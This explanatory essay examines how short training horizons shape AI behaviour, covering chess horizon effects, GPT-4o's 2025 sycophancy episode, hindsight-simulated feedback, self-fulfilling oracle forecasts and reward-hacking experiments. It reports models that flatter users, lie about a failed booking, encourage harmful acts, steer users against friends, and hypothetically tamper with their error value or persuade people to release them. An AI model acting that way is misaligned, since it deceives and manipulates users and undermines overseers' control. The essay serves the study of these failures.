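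Another remedy is to search forced lines more deeply. Giving check is a good delaying tactic because the opponent has to respond, which uses two plies without changing the underlying threat. Many programs therefore add a ply to the search after every check, and often after a recapture too. The lecture notes describe a way to keep these extensions from continuing forever: each move uses 24 units of depth and an extension gives back fewer than 24, so the remaining depth always falls. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, recalls that some programmers in the 1980s had their programs follow suspicious lines a few plies further, which made horizon traps harder to set.

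These extensions work only for the kinds of delay the programmer has thought of. White's first delaying move in the bishop example is neither a check nor a recapture. Programmers had also tried searching two plies beyond the end of any line that looked like a new best line. Berliner pointed out that this exposes threats that take one move to carry out but not those that take two or more.

Berliner therefore expected little from "merely shifting the horizon". Chess programs had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973, which he took as a sign that the usual design was near its limit. His own program, CAPS-II, used more chess knowledge to decide which moves to examine. It regularly searched 10 plies deep, while the best programs searched 5, but it did not play a good complete game.

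Greater depth helped far more than he expected. In 1980, Belle, which ran on special chess hardware, won a playoff for the world computer championship against Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that examined only selected moves. Marsland took this as perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search could more than make up for a lack of knowledge. Forty years later, Friedel put the position with the doomed rook on a web page so that readers could see the old mistake. He gave up the idea because the page's chess engine won easily even with a thousandth of a second per move.

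The Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* quotes a 1998 exchange in which Hyatt joked that the only thing to do was to get faster. Another programmer, Amir Ban, replied that horizon effects usually limited a program's strength more than search depth did, and that searching everything more deeply was a poor way to reduce them. Hyatt later said that greater depth and better extensions had made the effect less visible, though he thought it was impossible to eliminate.

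### Teaching the program what is already lost

The third remedy is a better evaluation function. If it recognizes that a trapped bishop is lost, the program gains nothing by postponing the capture, because the loss already shows in the score. The evaluation then covers the moves that the search doesn't reach. (An overseer's estimate of future value plays the same part in MONA.)

Neural networks can learn some of this. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) plays a pawn move to trap a rook. It also recognizes a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can never break down. Fortresses are hard for an ordinary search, which can look dozens of plies ahead without finding a win or proving that there is none.

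Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program can play chess by evaluating moves without searching ahead. They used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to score 15.3 billion moves and trained a network to predict the scores. The network scores each legal move in the current position and plays the best one. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games against humans and solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, many of which require several correct moves in a row.

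Search still helped a great deal. In the researchers' tournament, the evaluation network of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, was rated 2418 on its own, while the full program with search was rated 2858. At that difference, the stronger player should score about 93% of the points. The networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained received only the current position, so they could not detect when a move would produce the same position for the third time and allow a draw.

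A learned evaluation can also miss an immediate checkmate. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a Leela network in a position where White can give checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. The paper attributes this to the network giving too much weight to a defensive consideration involving one of its pawns. Searching one ply ahead would have found the mate. Strong engines therefore combine search with learned evaluation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, the strongest engine at the time, as using both alpha-beta search and a neural network.

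### The right goal with too little foresight

The goal of the three-ply program that gives up its rook is to win the game. It does not discount later losses, so a bishop lost on the third ply counts as much as one lost on the first. If the search goes deep enough to include the bishop's capture, the program makes the better choice with the same goal and the same piece values. The depth needed may vary by position, so deeper search can correct the mistake in any given position without ruling it out in all of them.

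Suppose a program can calculate ten moves ahead but counts only the material left after each side has made two moves. In the bishop example, it would foresee Black's push to c4 and the capture of the bishop. It would still give up the pawn on e5, because the bishop would then be captured on the third move, too late to be counted. Searching further ahead would only make the program better at delaying losses until after the second move.

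Gerald Tripard, whose chess program played a match against an MIT program in 1968, blurred this difference when he compared the horizon effect to politics. In a letter quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, he described politicians who win workers' support by promising generous pensions that come due after they leave office. Some of these politicians may misjudge the cost, as the chess program misjudges its position, and a better forecast might change their minds. Others may know the cost and not mind, because someone else will have to pay.

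Chess programs stopped making most of their useless sacrifices because faster computers and better methods let them search further ahead, with no change to the programs' goal. If an AI agent avoids seeking power only because it doesn't plan far enough ahead, it could start seeking power just as easily once it does.

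## The chatbot trained on immediate ratings: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

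The chess programs in the previous section stopped calculating too soon. The people who rated GPT-4o had to judge its advice before they could know the results of following it.

### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI published a longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It explained that OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, rating the responses the model writes. The rating combines several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

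The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's posts don't mention retraining the model without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the thumbs data caused.

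Before the release, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process did not include a test for it. The company went with the good test results despite the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

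The A/B test was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training on those ratings makes a model more flattering, the flattery will tend to look like an improvement in a test that uses the same ratings.

OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend, partly through user feedback, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. Monitoring as quick as that weekend's can only catch problems that appear within days.

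### How rating one reply at a time rewards flattery

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to leave his job and put his savings into a café. The chatbot could call the plan brilliant, or it could point out that he has no money set aside for a slow first year. He gives the flattering reply a thumbs-up, and training makes similar replies more likely.

Eight months later the café closes. Nobody goes back to change the rating, so the training update is the same as it would have been if the café had succeeded. If he complains to the chatbot, his thumbs-down applies to its latest reply, and the advice that hurt him keeps its good score.

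Other reward signals can outweigh the thumbs, which is why the mix matters. Say that the candid reply scores 0.8 on all the other signals and 0.5 on thumbs, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of w and everything else has 1 − w, flattery gets the higher total when

0.9w + 0.6(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 1/3. At a weight of 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 0.5, it loses by 0.65 to 0.75. These numbers are invented, but they show how a new signal that is useful in itself can change which reply training favours. The loss of the man's savings appears in neither total.

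This can happen without the model planning for a thumbs-up or having any view about the café. Even a model that could predict the closure perfectly would get more reward for the flattering reply, so the remedy that worked for chess programs would not help. Raising the discount factor, γ, would not help either. When an episode consists of one reply and one score, there are no later rewards for γ to multiply, so the total reward is the same at γ = 0 and γ = 0.99.

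The short horizon therefore came from the ratings, which measured users' immediate reactions. OpenAI's account gives no reason to think that GPT-4o itself cared only about the present, or that it was trying to get good ratings at all.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced the effect on a small scale in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another setting, when the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, it learned to tell the customer that the booking had gone through, because the customer couldn't see the error and gave the lie a good rating.

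The researchers then ran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from background details, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were often no worse than before training. The tests OpenAI promised to add may therefore miss harmful behaviour that appears only with a few users.

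Another language model supplied the ratings, so the experiment cannot show how many real people reward bad advice. But Williams and colleagues list "myopia" among the reasons real users might reward it, since they can give an answer a high rating before its bad effects appear.

### What happens to users later

OpenAI's posts contain no measurements of how the April version affected its users. The best evidence on the effects of pleasing answers comes from experiments with other chatbots.

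In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in an eight-turn chat with an AI model that either supported or criticized what they had done.

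Those who had talked to the supportive model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points (about 10%) less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, this willingness was 28% and 21% lower. Across the three experiments, participants still rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back with similar questions.

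This pattern makes thumbs-up ratings misleading, but the study measured intentions straight after a single session and did not follow participants to see whether their friendships suffered. The comparison model's responses also criticized what participants had done, so some of the difference may be due to the criticism rather than the flattery.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. All three chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

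Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one did, and felt better afterwards. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but felt only 0.13 points better understood by people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

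The effects are small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well understood participants felt by other people. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the loss of satisfaction grows or levels off.

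In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This casts doubt on one remedy in OpenAI's first post, letting users choose among several default personalities.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some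 users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

People who click a rating button may differ from those who don't, and such conversations may be popular for other reasons. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people want to defer to an AI. But the finding comes from real users giving the same kind of rating that OpenAI used for training.

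### The argument for longer-horizon signals

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this problem alignment myopia, which they define as a narrow focus on users' immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They want training to account for how months or years of use affect people's thinking, relationships, emotional lives and sense of agency.

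Their paper synthesizes earlier research and reports no experiment of its own. It cites all three of the 2026 studies above, so it should not count as separate confirmation of them. Its main contribution is to show how widely the argument might apply. For example, an answer that completes a student's assignment can earn a good rating and leave the student less able to do the next one. The paper also cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made them more productive, but their expertise gradually eroded. Denton and colleagues do not claim that training methods are the only cause of such effects, and they cite cases where AI use has helped people over time, such as by easing loneliness.

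They take a warning from recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites. Early versions maximized clicks and likes. Platforms later switched to longer-term measures, such as whether users kept coming back, but a site can achieve that by making people addicted. The same could happen with chatbots. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised people's stated likelihood of returning by about 13%, so a company that replaced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with retention would lengthen the horizon but might still reward flattery. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would heavily weight "long-term user satisfaction". How much that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction.

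Measuring people's well-being is much harder than collecting immediate ratings. Diaries and repeated surveys are difficult to run at the scale training needs, and their results usually arrive after a company has built the model. Outcomes are also hard to trace to one reply. If a user's café fails, for example, the cause might be roadworks rather than the chatbot's advice.

Then someone has to decide what counts as good for the user. A person may knowingly prefer comfort to criticism, and cultures differ in what they regard as a good life. Denton and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and want developers to balance immediate and long-term benefits without imposing a single idea of welfare.

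### Letting raters see a simulated outcome

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a way to include later consequences in the rating without waiting for them. Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. In their method, a language model simulates what the user would do next and what would result, and the rater sees this simulated outcome before giving a score.

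Take a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution, in a shop that has none. Buying a suitable set at the lowest price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that a set has 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, the purchase seems to be worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so the lie gets a higher immediate rating. In the simulation, the shopper takes the television home and finds that it lacks 8K. The lie is then worth −1, so the honest answer scores higher.

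The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. It works from the product's details, not the chatbot's sales talk, so although it may sometimes be wrong about a television, the chatbot cannot make it wrong by lying to the shopper. This makes it better than immediate ratings, which a chatbot can raise by creating false expectations.

The researchers trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, with a larger model playing the user and the judge. When they trained on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the shopping advice fell below zero. They then tested two of the shopping models on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose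 whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the better model. An A/B test based on immediate ratings, like the one OpenAI relied on, could easily have missed the difference.

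Shopping is an easy case, though, because a television's 8K support is a yes-or-no fact that the buyer learns as soon as the television arrives. Nobody has a comparable simulator for how a hundred supportive conversations affect a marriage. Liang and colleagues accept that situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

### How a longer horizon can reward steering

Hindsight ratings stop a chatbot from gaining by misleading the user about an outcome. But the chatbot can still influence what the user does next, and therefore the outcome itself. In a shop this is mostly welcome, because the chatbot scores well by leading people to the right product. In personal matters, it could score well by leading people into whatever makes them give high ratings later.

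In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings in the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful step. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, and it looked only one turn ahead. But training rewarded the model for steering users only because it counted their ratings after the first reply.

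The café owner could face the same problem. Suppose that the company now asks him for a second rating after eight months and adds it to the first. The chatbot has a third possible reply, which praises the plan and also persuades him that friends who doubt it are jealous. He then hears less criticism, and if the café fails, he blames them. With invented ratings from 0 to 1, the totals might be:

| Reply | Rating now | Rating after eight months | Total |
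|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Flattering, and turns him against his friends | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

If only the first rating counts, simple flattery scores highest. When the second rating is included, the candid reply scores higher than simple flattery, as the company intended, but the manipulative reply scores higher than both. The longer horizon protects the man only if someone other than him judges the result, or if the chatbot never comes across the manipulative reply in training, which a more capable system is less likely to miss.

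Feedback collected over a longer period lets training count harms that an instant rating misses, but it also gives the system an incentive to influence everything that happens before the final score, including what users want and whom they trust. Feedback based on outcomes can even bring back the problem MONA was meant to prevent, multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a series of actions its designers did not want.

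Rating single replies has a real advantage here. It rewarded GPT-4o for flattering people, but not for spending months making them easier to please.

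## The forecaster that should ignore what its forecasts cause

Some researchers have hoped to make a powerful AI system safe by letting it only answer questions. They call such a system an oracle, and an obvious way to train one is to score its forecasts for accuracy. An oracle cannot move money or send messages, but people act on its answers. If a trusted oracle forecasts a bank run, depositors may respond by rushing to withdraw their savings, so the forecast causes the run.

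A high score then no longer proves that the oracle described the world well, since the oracle may have made the world easier to describe. The proposed safeguard is a forecaster that reports what it expects and gives no weight to what its report will cause.

### A bank run in numbers

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a bank run. Readers react to the forecast, so the real probability q depends on p:

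q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If p is 10%, 60% or 90%, one of the brackets is zero, so q equals p. All three forecasts are honest, because each is correct once people have read it. Mathematicians call them fixed points.

Suppose the newspaper scores the AI with the quadratic rule, a standard measure of accuracy. For a yes-or-no event, the score is 1 minus twice the squared error, where the error is the distance between p and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for no run). The expected score works out as

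1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)²

The term 2q(1 − q) penalizes uncertainty and is largest when a run has a 50% chance of happening. The term 2(p − q)² penalizes any difference between the announced probability and the real one. If the forecast has no effect on q, the AI can reduce only the second penalty, so it scores best by announcing p = q. A scoring rule that rewards honesty in this way is called proper. But if the forecast affects q, the AI can also raise its score by making the outcome more certain.

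| Forecast | Real chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

A forecast of 100% earns the highest expected score. It overstates the probability of a run by 5.4 percentage points, but that error lowers the score much less than the near-certainty of the outcome raises it. An AI that knows how readers react and maximizes its expected score will therefore forecast a run with certainty, which makes a run very likely. It will do this even if it has no wish to harm the bank and no interest in what happens after the run.

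A newspaper can do only limited damage this way. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post from January 2023, Rubi and Johannes worry about systems with far more influence. They point out that life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence.

### Changing the scoring rule

One seemingly simple remedy is a better scoring rule. Most scoring-rule theory assumes that forecasts do not affect events, and an early paper from 1956 stated this assumption explicitly. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) dropped the assumption and found that proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. He also constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model where the user can audit the forecaster.

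Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%, so the problem extends beyond odd cases like the bank run. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they could design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as they liked, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. They also proved that their method does not extend to questions with three or more possible outcomes, such as most questions about prices and many about elections.

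*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) looks at forecasts that are conditional on some further fact. For example, the AI might state how likely a bank run is if a tenth of depositors withdraw their money on Monday. Publishing the forecast may change how many people withdraw on Monday, but it may have little effect on what happens once they have. This helps only if such a fact exists and the forecast can't affect the outcome in any other way.

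Even under a rule that perfectly rewarded honesty, the newspaper's forecasts of 10% and 90% would be equally honest and earn the same score, but depositors would much prefer the first.

### What indifference leaves open

Suppose the AI ignores its own influence. The newspaper covers many similar banks, and each month the AI announces, as its forecast, the share of them that suffered a run the month before. If it first guesses 59%, slightly fewer banks suffer runs than it announced, so the next forecast is lower, and the figure keeps falling until it settles near 10%. If the AI starts at 61%, the figure climbs to about 90%.

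In both cases, the AI ends up equally accurate without steering the outcome. Indifference removes its motive for causing runs, but a difference of two percentage points in its first guess determines whether most of the banks suffer one. Oesterheld and colleagues found that several ordinary procedures, including repeated retraining and prediction markets, lead to forecasts at or near a fixed point. This favors honest forecasts but does not ensure that the fixed point is a good one.

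A fixed point can also have little to do with what would have happened without the forecast. *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1 million but first asks the charity to predict the amount. The donor then gives £1 less than the charity predicts, with a minimum of zero. The only accurate prediction is zero, and it would still be zero if the original cheque had been for £2 million. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million.

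The post concedes that donors like this are implausible and that most forecasts change behaviour only slightly, but says larger effects are likely when a forecast suggests a new course of action. If an AI predicts that a profitable company will earn nothing next year, the owner may assume the AI has foreseen a disaster and close the company, which would make the forecast correct.

A forecaster can be myopic without ignoring such effects. A myopic oracle ignores only how its answer affects later questions. What Rubi and Johannes call a consequence-blind oracle also ignores how its answer affects the event in question. The AI that announces that a bank run is certain can be perfectly myopic (γ = 0) and still have a reason to cause the run, because the run happens before it receives its score.

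Myopia does prevent other kinds of manipulation, because a myopic oracle has no incentive to influence which questions it gets later or how many. An oracle that maximizes its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer would score higher if it got a rapid stream of easy ones, and might give a worse answer today to bring that about. One that minimizes its total error would do better if people stopped asking it questions.

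Rubi and Johannes are less sure that consequence-blindness would make the oracle's answer unique. Even if a sophisticated oracle ignores its own influence, its model of the world could include an identical system whose forecasts people read. To predict what people will do, it would have to predict that system's forecast, and so might end up searching for a fixed point after all. One remedy is to have the oracle assume that people will hear a simpler program's forecast instead. This gives it a definite question to answer, though someone has to choose that program.

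They also suggest that training may produce an oracle that reports its estimates without trying to maximize its score. If a forecast of 80% and a forecast of 30% would each make itself true, a score-maximizer picks 80%, because the outcome is then more certain. An oracle that only reports its estimates has no reason to prefer either. Reporting takes less calculation and scores just as well whenever forecasts don't affect outcomes, so training on past events might favour it, though no known method guarantees this.

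### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design that removes the forecast's influence from every case that earns a reward. Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance that the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic judge then waits for the event and scores the hidden answer. In all other cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. If E is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 when it is not, and S is the score for accuracy, the reward is

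R = E × S

The oracle can be rewarded for an answer only if nobody reads it. It therefore does best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden, so q no longer depends on p. Proper scoring rules work again, and there is one correct answer. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke called this a counterfactual oracle.

The design also protects against an oracle that tries to persuade people to release it. If anyone reads its message, the episode has already ended without reward, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading them. This holds only if the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic judge and cares about nothing beyond the present episode. If it had a goal for next year, it could pursue that goal through the answers people read, and the zero reward would not deter it.

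Armstrong and O'Rourke tested such an oracle in a small experiment, training a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the network's prediction became public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been otherwise plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned only from hidden predictions. Its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones, which shows the main limitation of this kind of oracle.

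Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody heard a prediction. The oracle predicts 6, investors hear it, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only public prediction that would prove correct is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An investor who wants to know the actual profit must therefore work out how much publishing the 6 will change it.

This limitation is an advantage for warnings. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, discusses a teacher who may hesitate to warn students that they will fail. If the warning makes them study, it proves false, and after too many false warnings students stop believing the teacher. He adds that it is often hard to know whether a prediction is more likely to fulfil or defeat itself, which makes good forecasters hard to identify. An oracle scored on what happens after people hear its warning has the same reason to keep quiet.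 A counterfactual oracle can predict the failure that would happen if it gave no warning, and its score does not fall when people prevent that failure.

Learning only from hidden answers is slow. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, it takes about 50,000 questions to give the oracle 500 scored examples. An automatic judge must also be able to settle each question. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for instance, doctors have to be ready to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden.

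People must also accept not getting an answer. If they would respond by asking another oracle the same question, the first may predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes describe a similar problem with two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if its own answer were hidden but people read the other's. The two may converge on a self-fulfilling forecast, although each would have been safe alone.

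Later variants drop parts of this design. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong argued that a simple program that predicts the next item in a sequence can be counterfactual without a reward function. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design in which answers disappear only in the imaginary world that the system uses for planning. Users lose no real answers, but the forecasts then depend on the system's model of a situation that never occurs.

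Armstrong and O'Rourke had also suggested a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that people already consider harmless, such as yes and no. People read every answer, so a forecast can still cause the outcome it predicts. The oracle also has to be myopic, because if it added up rewards over many questions, it might give answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination.

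### Predict-O-Matic and partial agency

Armstrong's design removes the effect of the forecast. In his October 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Demski asked whether ordinary training might produce a forecaster that ignores this effect anyway. The story is part of the series of posts that began with *Partial Agency*.

In the story, a start-up is building a machine to forecast everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that people will trade and vote based on its forecasts, so several answers could be correct and the machine will need some way to choose. The founder suggests choosing at random. The intern objects that the fate of nations may depend on the choice, and wants to teach the machine human values so that it picks the best future. The founder is horrified, because nobody would trust a forecaster that secretly decides what will happen to them.

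An engineer proposes a solution, arguing that the machine does not choose between futures or treat its answer as an action with consequences. In its calculations, the answer to a question and the event it expects are the same thing.

Demski calls this kind of limited optimization partial agency. When a belief and the world disagree, a good forecaster changes the belief, even though it could also reduce the error by changing the world. Similarly, an agent that leaves its off switch alone passes up one way of achieving its goal. Demski calls an agent that uses every available means a full agent.

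He had tended to assume that full agency would win in the long run, because an agent with more ways to reach its goal should outperform one with fewer. On that view, a safety plan based on partial agency works against a strong pressure toward full agency. In *Partial Agency* he came to doubt this assumption, because training on separate questions does little to reward a network for making later questions easier. He did not claim that every learning method produces partial agents.

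Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, objected that a model could be myopic and still change the world to suit its answer. Training might produce a system whose goal is to keep the error value in the computer's memory low. At first, the easiest way would be to give good answers. But a system that understood the computer well enough might take it over and overwrite the value while answering a single question. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because training tends to favour goals that are easier to specify. Demski agreed with Dai that being myopic differs from not changing the world to suit an answer, and that myopia may be the weaker condition.

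### An experiment in which short-sighted training failed

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the part of the argument that concerns later questions by studying when a learner scored one step at a time will start making later steps easier. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it will later meet. An incentive is "hidden" if it exists but the learner does not act on it.

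Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on what it did the step before:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. The agent should therefore cooperate if γ is above 0.5 and defect if it is below. The researchers set γ to 0, so an agent that cooperated failed the test. "Cooperating" here means accepting a loss now for a later gain, which is also how an agent would acquire power.

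They first trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely when it brings a high reward. These agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned at γ = 0, but the selection process ranked agents by their reward at the end of each interval, which gave an advantage to those that had cooperated one step earlier.

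This does not explain why agents also cooperated when selection happened after every step. The researchers give an example with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 0.5 and replaces another agent with a copy of itself. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected earlier. The copy therefore replaces the original, and defection does not spread.

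Two further experiments separated these explanations. In one, a second REINFORCE process did the selecting, and cooperation appeared only if that process added up rewards over more than one step. The other used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, without a population or selection. At γ = 0, 10 of 30 agents still ended up cooperating most of the time.

The Q-learning agents failed because they could not observe their previous action. An agent that usually cooperates tends to earn 0 when it cooperates, while one that usually defects tends to earn −0.5 when it defects. If the agent averages its rewards without accounting for the previous step, cooperating can look at least as good as defecting. The researchers had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result, and the agents always learned to defect when they didn't. But some of the failures persisted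 for 50,000 steps.

Each agent in the REINFORCE and population experiments was a single adjustable number, so it could not plan ahead. The way training compared and selected the agents made them act as if they valued the next step. Setting γ to 0 therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A company that trains several models and keeps the one that performs best over several months also selects over a longer period than any single reward covers, though from far fewer candidates.

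The researchers' remedy was context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each agent to a different copy after every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever agent comes next. This cut cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although it still reached 20% with ten agents and selection at every step. All the Q-learning agents passed the test.

Context swapping did not work in a more realistic test, a simulated news site. Readers became more interested in the kinds of article they saw, and those who disliked the recommendations tended to stop visiting. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also caused larger changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. These larger changes appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so the better recommenders exploited the effect. The researchers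 built these effects into the simulation, so it cannot show how large they are on a real site.

Swapping made little difference there, probably because the copies of the site developed different audiences, and what worked on one no longer suited another. It would not help with the bank-run forecast either, because the run affects the score for the same question. And swapping is impossible for a forecaster that the whole public reads, because there is no second copy of the world to move it to.

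## The agent confined to one room and one episode

The counterfactual oracle earned rewards only for answers that nobody read. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design in which a person reads every answer but is locked in a room with the agent until the scoring is over. They proved that, under certain assumptions, BoMAI very probably ends up with no reason to seek power outside the room.

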